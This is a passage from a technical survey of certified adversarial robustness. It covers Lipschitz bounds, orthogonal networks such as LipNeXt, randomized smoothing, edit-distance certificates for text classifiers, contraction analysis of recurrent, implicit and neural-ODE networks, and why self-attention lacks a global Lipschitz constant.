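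ul Abdeen and colleagues limit L during training instead. On handwritten digits, their convex formulation produced a network with a certified L of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for ordinary training. For larger networks they check each layer's norm only in a random low-dimensional subspace. The resulting bound is again a product of layer norms, and it holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It is cheap: training ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 5.4 gigabytes of memory, against 117 for a competing semidefinite method. But the bound for that network was about 65,000, at which even a margin of 10 gives a Euclidean radius of only 0.0001. Their comparisons also give L and accuracy without margins, so a lower L in them doesn't necessarily mean a larger radius.

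Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, took a condition from control theory called incremental dissipativity and applied it to each layer. For any two inputs to a layer that differ by Δu, with outputs that differ by Δy, they require

Δuᵀ·Δy ≥ δ·‖Δy‖² + ν·‖Δu‖².

The left side is at most ‖Δu‖·‖Δy‖, so if δ is positive and ν is not negative, the output difference is at most 1/δ times the input difference. The constants δ and ν can differ between layers, and extra stability in one layer can make up for a lack of it in another. This gives the designer more freedom than holding every spectral norm to the same limit. Rahnama and colleagues argue that using the same limit everywhere reduces accuracy without giving the most robust network. They also find that residual blocks need tighter limits than plain layers for the same robustness.

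Software can issue a false certificate even when any of these proofs is correct. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues checked one widely used implementation and presented a model with certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of a test set of digits, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Rounding can also invalidate certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a network computed in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding makes its output jump. Murray constructed networks for which a certifier that was correct in real arithmetic issued false certificates on ordinary test images. The remedy is to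 bound the rounding error over the whole ball of permitted inputs and require the margin to cover both that error and the change allowed by the Lipschitz bound.

### Networks built to have L = 1

A tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant cannot help much if the network really does amplify small changes. The alternative is to design every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of the layers' constants is also at most 1 and no estimate is needed after training.

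Shrinking everything would easily meet this limit, but it would also shrink the margins. If each of 32 layers reduced the relevant difference by a tenth, only 3.4% of it would reach the output. These designers therefore want to preserve distances across the layers, with L = 1 and as little contraction as possible. An orthogonal matrix preserves distances because it rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, and all its singular values are 1.

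Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the constraint. The first group adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared norm of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when the columns of W are orthonormal. Training has to balance this penalty against the rest of the loss, so the weights end up only roughly orthogonal and the bound isn't strict. The second group computes W from unconstrained parameters θ by a formula that always gives a suitable matrix, such as dividing a matrix by its spectral norm or taking the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. The third group changes the optimiser so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

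The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards negative values, and a stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value function without losing gradient. Many certified networks instead use activations that sort values, such as MinMax, which takes two numbers and outputs the larger and the smaller. Residual connections also solve the problem. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 as closely as desired on a bounded region. Whether this extends to functions with several outputs is an open question.

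With L fixed, only a larger margin can enlarge the radius, and ordinary training does not optimise for the margins a certificate needs. The simplest remedy is a hinge loss, which penalises an example until its margin reaches √2·L·ε for the target radius ε. A common alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before applying the usual cross-entropy loss, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds the others by at least the offset. Dividing the scores by a larger temperature in the same loss raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. More recent losses set the offset according to which incorrect class is closest, or give less weight to examples whose margin is already large.

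### LipNeXt

Earlier networks of this kind were mostly small. Some had more than a hundred million parameters, and one had 1.1 billion, but the gains from extra size levelled off quickly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, identified the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal as the main obstacle and scaled the approach to two billion parameters.

Their optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix directly. It removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), which gives another orthogonal matrix. Computing the exponential exactly takes a lot of computation, but large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of its Taylor series are usually enough. The approximation errors build up, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with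 the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

A network for images also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with one-pixel shifts of a quarter of the channels, split between the four directions. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix before each shift and by its transpose afterwards varies which features move. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

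The table gives results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each Euclidean radius. All figures are percentages. The extra data are images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
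|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | Yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
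| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | No | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the larger model has better clean accuracy but worse certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter model's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 11.6 points, and then doubling the model's size added another 0.9. Certified accuracy at large radii therefore seems to have been limited more by data than by model size.

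LipNeXt beat earlier networks with L = 1 on most of these measures. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, two older designs, AOL and SLL, had higher certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (49.0% and 47.1%), although their clean accuracies were only 71.6% and 73.3%. With extra data, LipNeXt's lead at that radius is small. Its model with 512 million parameters reached 55.8%, compared with 54.5% for BRONet, a 2025 design with 68 million.

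On full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for two radii, without extra data. At radius 36/255, the one-billion-parameter model had 55.9% clean and 40.3% certified accuracy, and the two-billion-parameter model had 57.0% and 41.2%. BRONet had reached 37.6% certified accuracy, or 40.7% with generated images, so much of LipNeXt's lead disappears when BRONet is trained on more data. The gain is clearer at radius 1, where the smaller model had 40.2% clean and 21.1% certified accuracy and the larger had 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network.

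Later work in 2026 seems to have turned to other problems, such as floating-point arithmetic (Murray) and the choice of L (Chiron and colleagues). Murray's result is also relevant to LipNeXt, because Hu and colleagues trained it in a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues note that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### What other defences guarantee, and at what cost

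Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. It needs no special architecture and tends to give higher robust accuracy than certified methods, but that accuracy holds only for the attacks tried. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that kept 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. The model's developers projected that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, a billion times what the model had used.

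Formal verification takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the prediction stays the same for every input within that radius. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Faster verifiers relax the problem and sometimes return no answer. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that even the leading verification competitions use only networks with under a million parameters for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Verification also does not change the network, so a fragile network will fail the check.

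Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or enormous. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified Euclidean radius is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is a margin certificate in disguise. Averaging over noise smooths the class probabilities so much that, after the conversion by Φ⁻¹, each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two of them has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by that gives the formula.

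The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. Nobody can compute the vote exactly, so it has to be estimated from thousands or tens of thousands of forward passes per image. This leaves a small chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1% according to Hu and colleagues. A network with a known L needs only one pass, and its certificate can be false only through the rounding and coding errors described above. For segmentation, Massena and colleagues found their Lipschitz method about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates.

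They also extended the certificate from a single label to an image in which every pixel has a label. Each pixel has its own radius, and for an attack of size ε in the Euclidean norm, the squared radii of the pixels whose labels change can add up to at most ε². If 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.1, an attack of size 0.5 can change at most 25 labels, because 25 × 0.1² = 0.5². The certificate can therefore guarantee that a certain share of pixels stay correct even when some may change.

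### Certificates for text

Text has no small continuous changes, and inserting a word shifts every word after it. The early certificates for text classifiers covered only word substitution, which keeps the length fixed, so they don't apply if even one word is inserted. They used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number entering the network with a range and calculates the range of possible outputs from each layer. If an attacker can put any word in any position, the ranges cover every sentence of that length and the method can't prove anything, so researchers allowed only substitutions from a short list of synonyms.

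Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, allows insertions and deletions as well as replacements. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Inside the network, the paper uses a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a character changes the embedded text by at most the norm of that character's embedding vector, and replacing one changes it by at most the distance between the two vectors. Each convolutional layer then multiplies the distance by at most the sum of the norms of its filter's slices. Multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz constant G for the margin M, and the certified number of edits is M/G rounded down. For example, a margin of 2.3 with G = 1 certifies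 two edits.

They trained classifiers with this constant held at 1. On AG-News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, 38.80% of test items were classified correctly and certified against any one-character edit, and 13.93% were classified correctly and certified against any two. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass, whereas an earlier method that covered only substitutions could need tens of thousands.

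*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains larger radii, counted in words, by smoothing. The method deletes each word with probability p, classifies the remaining text, and repeats, counting each result as a vote. If two texts differ by r edits, the deletions remove all the edited words with probability p^r, leaving identical texts. The leading class's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount, so the prediction holds as long as 2(1 − p^r) is no more than the gap between them.

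The formula limits the radius however confident the classifier is. With p = 0.9 and a unanimous vote, p^r must be at least 0.5, which allows at most six edits. The median radius was six on two datasets that used this deletion rate, one of spam averaging 228 words per message and one of unreliable news averaging 270. It was two for film reviews averaging 231 words, and eight, at p = 0.95, for satirical and real news averaging 385. A radius of eight edits is about 2% of the words in an average article from that last dataset. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop on film reviews, where a single word such as "not" can decide the answer. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each prediction, another 4,000 for its radius, and a confidence level of 95%.

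The bank from the previous section could put such a classifier in front of its assistant to screen out requests for other customers' details. The certificate would stop an attacker who relies on a few typos or inserted words. It would not cover a complete rewording, let alone sustained pressure over a long conversation. It also would not cover the assistant's own replies. The certified models here only choose among a few labels. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

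### Accuracy, relevance and correctness

Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0%, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because if two images of different classes are a distance d apart, no classifier can label both correctly with radii that add up to more than d. But fixing L at 1 doesn't by itself rule out any set of predictions, because dividing the scores of any network with a finite L by that L leaves its predictions and radii unchanged. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from how networks are trained under the constraint. With L = 1 and the usual loss function, scores near a boundary cannot differ enough to give a confident prediction, and Chiron and colleagues found such a network much less accurate than one with L = 32.

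Their method adjusts L after each pass through the training data. It raises L if the network's predicted probabilities are too cautious and lowers L if they are too confident, until the probabilities match how often the network is right. This is a principled way to choose a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though it doesn't remove the trade-off. More data helps with both. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

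A harder objection to answer is that the certified changes are not the ones people care about. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 36/255 alters each colour value by about two thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left looks trivial to a person but can be a far larger change in the Euclidean norm. Edit distance has the same fault, because it does not track meaning. Still, these certificates cover every change within the radius, including attacks nobody has thought of. The Lipschitz argument also works in any metric for which each layer can be bounded, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed for edit distance. But covering paraphrases would require a metric that places paraphrases close together and changes of meaning far apart, and none of the methods above has one.

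Even in the right metric, a certificate would show only that a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited radius everywhere. If the bank's filter labelled a malicious request harmless by a wide margin, the certificate would prove that the filter also lets through every variant within the certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but measuring it requires correct labels, which the bank has for its test set but not for customers' requests.

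## Proving contraction in recurrent, implicit and continuous-depth networks

A finite Lipschitz constant is enough to certify a single forward pass, but if a network applies the same map repeatedly, differences can build up unless the map contracts. Recurrent, implicit and continuous-depth networks all work by repetition.

- A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its state at each step.
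- An implicit network, or deep equilibrium network, has no fixed number of layers. For an input u it solves x = φ(Wx + Bu), where φ is the activation function, and computes its output from the solution. An endless stack of identical layers would give the same x if it settled. Without some condition on the weights W, there may be no solution or several.
- A neural ordinary differential equation has continuous depth. The input sets the state at time 0, the state follows x' = f(x, t), where x' is its rate of change, and a final layer reads the state at time T.

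### The matrix measure

The norm of a matrix A limits how much a single multiplication by A can stretch a difference. The matrix measure, or logarithmic norm, limits how fast a difference can grow under x' = Ax. Over a short time h, the equation multiplies a difference by roughly I + hA, so the growth rate is at most

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero.

Unlike a norm, this number can be negative, and then every difference shrinks. In the maximum norm it is

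μ∞(A) = max over rows i of (a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|).

The norm ‖A‖∞ has the same formula with |a_ii| in place of a_ii, so the two can differ only when A has a negative diagonal entry.

In the network x' = −x + φ(Wx + u), φ acts on each neuron separately and has a slope between 0 and 1, as tanh and ReLU do. The Jacobian is −I + DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the current slopes d_i. Row i contributes −1 + d_i·(w_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |w_ij|) to the measure, and this is at most −1 + max(0, μ∞(W)) because d_i lies between 0 and 1. So if μ∞(W) is below 1, the network contracts at the rate 1 − max(0, μ∞(W)) for every input.

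The matrix W with rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3) has row values −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Its measure is the larger value, 0.7, so the contraction rate is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gap between two runs at least halves every 2.3 time units, and a lasting difference in the input moves the state by at most 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 times the size of that difference. The norm of W is 2.5, so these weights would fail a test that requires a Lipschitz constant below 1.

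The two tests disagree because the first neuron inhibits itself with weight −2. In continuous time the state moves gradually, and the inhibition pulls any deviation back. In the discrete network x(k+1) = φ(Wx(k) + u), the inhibition acts a full step late and overshoots. With ReLU and u = (3, −2), the state (1, 0) is a fixed point, but from (1.1, 0) the first coordinate goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and 0, and then alternates between 3 and 0 for ever. The plain Lipschitz test is therefore wrong only about the continuous network.

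A computer simulates a continuous-time network in discrete steps, so a proof for continuous time does not automatically apply to the program that runs the network. Simulating the equation with time step α means replacing x by (1 − α)x + α·φ(Wx + u) at each step. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) proves that under the maximum-norm condition this update contracts for every α up to 1/(1 + m), where −m is the most negative diagonal entry of W. In this example, m = 2, so α can be at most 1/3. At that value the contraction factor is 0.9, and the run from (1.1, 0) reaches the fixed point in one step.

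### Conservative conditions

The bound of 3.33 is loose for this network. Across all possible slopes, the largest shift of the equilibrium is 1.79 times the change in the input.

As in the earlier linear example, a different weighting can improve the rate. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, find the best weights by solving a series of linear programs, which takes little computation. They also prove that checking two extreme cases covers every combination of slopes, even though n neurons have 2^n combinations at the extremes alone. For the W above, counting the first neuron's deviations 4.8 times as heavily lowers the measure from 0.7 to 0.38 and doubles the rate to 0.62. However, converting back to the ordinary maximum norm multiplies the bound by 4.8. The new bound, 4.8·e^(−0.62t), is weaker than the old e^(−0.3t)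 for the first five time units. The bound on the input's effect also rises from 3.33 to 7.7, so an engineer concerned with lasting disturbances would do better with the slower rate.

Sometimes no weighting of the maximum norm can prove contraction, as Kuang and Lin showed for spiralling systems. The formula for the measure in this norm ignores the signs of connections between neurons, so it misses the cancellation when one neuron excites another that inhibits it in return. Davydov and colleagues give the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose measure is 2 under the best weighting of the maximum norm but only 1 in the Euclidean norm. Multiplied by 0.6, the matrix has measures of 1.2 and 0.6, so it passes only the Euclidean test. The best Euclidean weights are harder to compute, because each step of the search requires solving a semidefinite program.

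*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives sharper Euclidean conditions for contraction and shows how they depend on the activation's slope range and on whether time is continuous or discrete. For example, a single tanh neuron with a self-connection of −5 contracts in continuous time because its Jacobian lies between −6 and −1. If we knew only that the activation's slope lies between −1 and 1, we would have to allow for a Jacobian of +4. In discrete time, the same neuron can amplify a small difference fivefold in one step. A condition that allows for negative slopes, or that treats continuous time as discrete, therefore rejects some networks that do contract. The paper also gives a formula that produces exactly the weight matrices its conditions allow. It applies the formula to implicit networks whose weights vary with the input, and reports competitive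 image classification with fewer parameters.

### Implicit networks

Jafarpour and colleagues call their design NEMON, for Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Network. If μ∞(W) is below 1, the equation x = φ(Wx + Bu) has exactly one solution for each input, and the mixed iteration above finds it. For an output y = Cx + Du, the Lipschitz constant from input to output, in the maximum norm, is at most

‖B‖·‖C‖ / (1 − max(0, μ∞(W))) + ‖D‖.

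With this value for L, the margin certificate for ordinary classifiers applies unchanged.

To keep W within the permitted set during training, the designer fixes a limit γ below 1 and trains an unrestricted matrix T instead. The off-diagonal entries of W are those of T, and each diagonal entry is γ + t_ii − Σ_j |t_ij|, where the sum includes j = i. Row i of the measure then comes to γ + t_ii − |t_ii|, which never exceeds γ. Every T therefore gives a valid network, so ordinary gradient descent works without any checks on W.

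On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, NEMON reached 97.7% accuracy with 100 neurons. An earlier design by El Ghaoui and colleagues, which limits ‖W‖∞ rather than the matrix measure, reached 97.2%, and MON, a Euclidean counterpart by Winston and Kolter, reached 97.6%. One pass through the training data took 9.8 seconds for NEMON, 5.8 for the norm-limited network and 9.5 for MON. Compared with the norm limit, NEMON's looser condition on the weights raised accuracy by half a percentage point and made each pass about 70% longer.

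Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training cut it by two orders of magnitude and made the network less sensitive to an attack that moves every pixel towards its inverse. On CIFAR-10, NEMON was also more robust than MON to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the loss. Its certificates were larger too, partly because Jafarpour and colleagues converted MON's Euclidean bound to the maximum norm, which can loosen the bound by a factor of up to 55 on images of this size.

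A single Lipschitz constant must cover the worst direction at every input, so the bound it gives for a particular input can be looser than necessary. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) also uses box bounds, a form of interval bound propagation that solves for a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value. This doubles the number of equations, but the same condition on W guarantees a unique solution, and the calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

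They trained a network of 100 neurons on MNIST to classify correctly even in the worst case within the box. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they certified 83.13% of test images, and accuracy under PGD was 85.84%. The box bounds therefore fail to certify at most 2.71% of test images that are in fact robust. A network trained without this objective had no certified images and 8.04% accuracy under attack.

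Training with the tighter bounds took 23.9 seconds per pass, compared with 9.8 for the Lipschitz bound, and checking 10,000 images took 11.3 seconds instead of 2.3. But with the Lipschitz bound, Jafarpour and colleagues found a very large gap between the share of images they could certify and the share that survived attack.

### Recurrent networks that contract for any parameters

For recurrent networks there are two things to guarantee: that the starting state fades, and that the whole output sequence changes little when the input sequence does. The incremental gain γ measures the latter. For two runs from the same state, with inputs u and v and outputs y and z,

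Σ‖y(t) − z(t)‖² ≤ γ²·Σ‖u(t) − v(t)‖²,

with both sums running from the first step up to any later one.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) proposed a family of models that can guarantee both. At each step the state follows a linear rule plus a correction w, which solves a small implicit network that depends on the state and the input. Stable linear systems and ordinary deep networks are special cases. The paper's definition of contraction allows an overshoot, a constant that multiplies q^t, like the factor of ten in the earlier linear example.

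The proof compares two runs and, much as LipSDP does, uses the limits on the activation's slope to derive a matrix inequality. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this inequality also ensures that the implicit equation for w has a unique solution. Earlier methods had to satisfy such inequalities at every training step, which restricted them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues instead use a formula to compute the weights from unrestricted parameters.

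A simplified model shows how such a formula works. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, removed the implicit equation and replaced the activation with any deep network g whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a one-dimensional state, the update is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·g(c·x(k) + input) + further terms in the input.

It contracts if |a| + |b·c| is below 1. Choose any numbers s, t, p and c, fix a small positive ε, and set

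E = ½(s² + t² + p² + c²) + ε, a = s·t/E, b = p/E.

Then |a| + |b·c| = (|s·t| + |p·c|)/E. Since |s·t| is at most ½(s² + t²) and |p·c| is at most ½(p² + c²), the sum is always below 1. In the full version, matrix products replace the squares.

The factor a can still be very close to 1. It is 0.9999 when s = t = 10, p = c = 0 and ε = 0.01, so a lasting disturbance can grow about 10,000-fold. Barbara and colleagues give a second formula that also keeps the gain below a chosen γ. It removes the direct linear path from input to output, which may limit what the model can represent when γ is small.

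R2DN ran between 14.5 and 45.7 times faster than recurrent equilibrium networks of similar size on five tasks. The tasks were modelling the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, estimating the state of a chemical reaction spread over space, controlling a linear system, and classifying MNIST and CIFAR-10 images read one pixel at a time. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, R2DN took 8.25 milliseconds rather than 225. It did slightly worse on the aircraft data and CIFAR-10, and better at estimating the reaction's state. All these models were contracting, but none had a prescribed gain, so the experiments did not measure how much a tight γ would reduce accuracy.

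Contraction also erases early input. If a model reads an MNIST image pixel by pixel and its state contracts with factor 0.99, the first pixel's influence on the state falls to about 0.0004 of its original size, times any overshoot, by the end of the image. To retain that influence, the network must keep its factor q close to 1, which makes 1/(1 − q) large. If the bank used a contracting recurrent model to read whole conversations, the effect of pressure that a customer applied a thousand tokens ago would fade, and so would the effect of an instruction at the start never to disclose account details.

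### Penalties instead of guarantees

The constructions so far guarantee contraction for every choice of parameters. A developer can instead add a term to the training loss that grows when the network violates the contraction condition. This is easier to apply to an existing architecture, but it encourages contraction without guaranteeing it.

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) describes two such penalties for neural differential equations. The first uses the Jacobian at the states the training images pass through. Even a penalty of zero would establish the condition only near those states, so it would prove nothing about two distant runs. The second penalises the weights directly, using row and column sums similar to those in the matrix measure. If this penalty were exactly zero, the condition would hold at every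 state, but training may leave a small violation if that improves accuracy.

They tested the weight penalty on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs. Salt-and-pepper noise corrupts individual pixels, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack. The figure beside each attack is the largest change to any pixel.

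| Perturbation | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, penalty | FashionMNIST, no penalty | FashionMNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 | 88 | 88 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 65 | 94 | 75 | 85 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 37 | 62 | 35 | 55 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 30% of pixels | 42 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 42 | 68 | 13 | 28 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 91 | 95 | 62 | 71 |
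| PGD, 0.03 | 36 | 66 | 11 | 26 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on clean images and improved it under every perturbation. Some defences appear to work only because they make the network's gradients useless to an attacker. Zakwan and colleagues checked for this by creating attacks on the unpenalised MNIST network and applying them to the penalised one. At 0.03, accuracy was 89.3% under the transferred PGD attack and 64.9% under a direct one. If the gradients had been useless, the direct attack should have been the weaker of the two.

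Contraction may not explain the improvement. The differential equation ran only from time 0 to 0.1, with a target rate of 2. Their condition limits the sum of the Jacobian and its transpose, which by the standard argument guarantees a rate of only 1, half the target. Even if the network fully met the condition, differences would be guaranteed to shrink only to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of their initial size. Accuracy also hardly changed when they varied the target rate from 0.1 to 15. The penalty may help mainly by stopping this part of the network from amplifying differences. The layers before and after it have no such constraint, so the classifier as a whole is not certified.

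Neural differential equations can also contract by construction. Kuang and Lin prove that, in the maximum norm and in the sum of absolute values, a Lipschitz equation never lets two runs move apart exactly when it has the form

x' = −γx + φ(x), where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

Here φ can be a whole network, so designing a stable equation reduces to designing a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Making γ strictly larger than that constant gives contraction at a fixed rate. Bounding the constant in these norms takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

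Two copies of a standard gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used recurrent network, may never converge if they start in different states, even on the same inputs. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) therefore replaces the GRU's update with −2.5z plus a gated tanh term, where z is the state. A tanh term with large weights could outweigh the decay from −2.5z, so the guarantee depends on limiting those weights. The paper gives −2.5 as an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part. Over 26,888 steps of validation data, however, the measured eigenvalue averaged −2.18 in the first layer and was −2.16 at worst. These values still indicate contraction, but they are above the stated bound, so the claimed rate needs checking before anyone relies on it.

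### Learned metrics

Since a system may contract only in an unusual metric, one can train a second network to find it. Pouladi (2026), in *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models*, trains a matrix M(x) that defines length at each state, together with the differential equation itself. Suppose that all eigenvalues of M lie between α₁ and α₂ and that squared lengths shrink at the rate β. Then

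distance at time t ≤ √(α₂/α₁)·e^(−βt/2)·(initial distance) + (2·α₂·ℓ/(α₁·β))·(largest input difference),

where ℓ is the sensitivity to the input.

The strength of the bound depends on the ratio α₂/α₁. If the ratio is 10,000 and β is 1, the bound allows an initial difference to grow a hundredfold and returns to the starting distance only after about 9.2 time units. The input term is 10,000 times what it would be in a metric with equal eigenvalues. Pouladi's construction keeps α₁ above a small positive floor, but that floor does not limit α₂, so a learned metric can satisfy the contraction condition by becoming badly distorted.

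The theorem also assumes that the penalty is zero at every state and input, while training evaluates it only on samples. On two standard oscillators, the Duffing and the Van der Pol, Pouladi's model had mean squared errors of 0.0010 and 0.0019 over 200 steps, compared with 0.19 and 0.35 for an ordinary neural differential equation. These lower errors do not establish contraction. Pouladi describes these systems as chaotic, and in a chaotic system nearby trajectories separate. A model that contracted everywhere could not reproduce that separation, so if the description is right, an accurate model must violate the contraction condition somewhere.

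### Scale

Most of these results come from small networks. The MNIST experiments with implicit networks used 100 neurons. Kuang and Lin, whose demonstrations had two and four state variables, remark that the literature on contraction in these norms has many theorems and few concrete examples. R2DN was tested on a larger problem, with sequences of 1,024 pixels, but the number of parameters in its linear part grows with the square of the state's dimension. Barbara and colleagues suggest avoiding this growth with low-rank matrices or many small linear systems in parallel, and leave detailed study of both to future work. State-space language models use recurrent states at a much larger scale, with simpler updates that make stability easier to enforce.

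## Bounding and measuring sensitivity inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and their designers did not build in conditions like those that make a recurrent or implicit network contract. Researchers can still study how much a transformer's layers amplify a difference between two inputs, either by deriving a bound from the weights or by measuring the amplification in a trained model. For the same model, the two results can differ by a factor of billions.

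A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates these vectors through a series of blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input. Most models also normalise each vector before each block by rescaling it to a standard size.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

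For token vectors x₁ to xₙ, an attention block computes a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average:

score(i, j) = xⱼᵀ·A·xᵢ

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j)·V·xⱼ

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Their argument works even when each token is a single number. Let the learned matrices A and V both equal 1, and put three tokens at 0, s and −s. The first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token moves slightly, its output moves (1 + 2s²)/3 times as far. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

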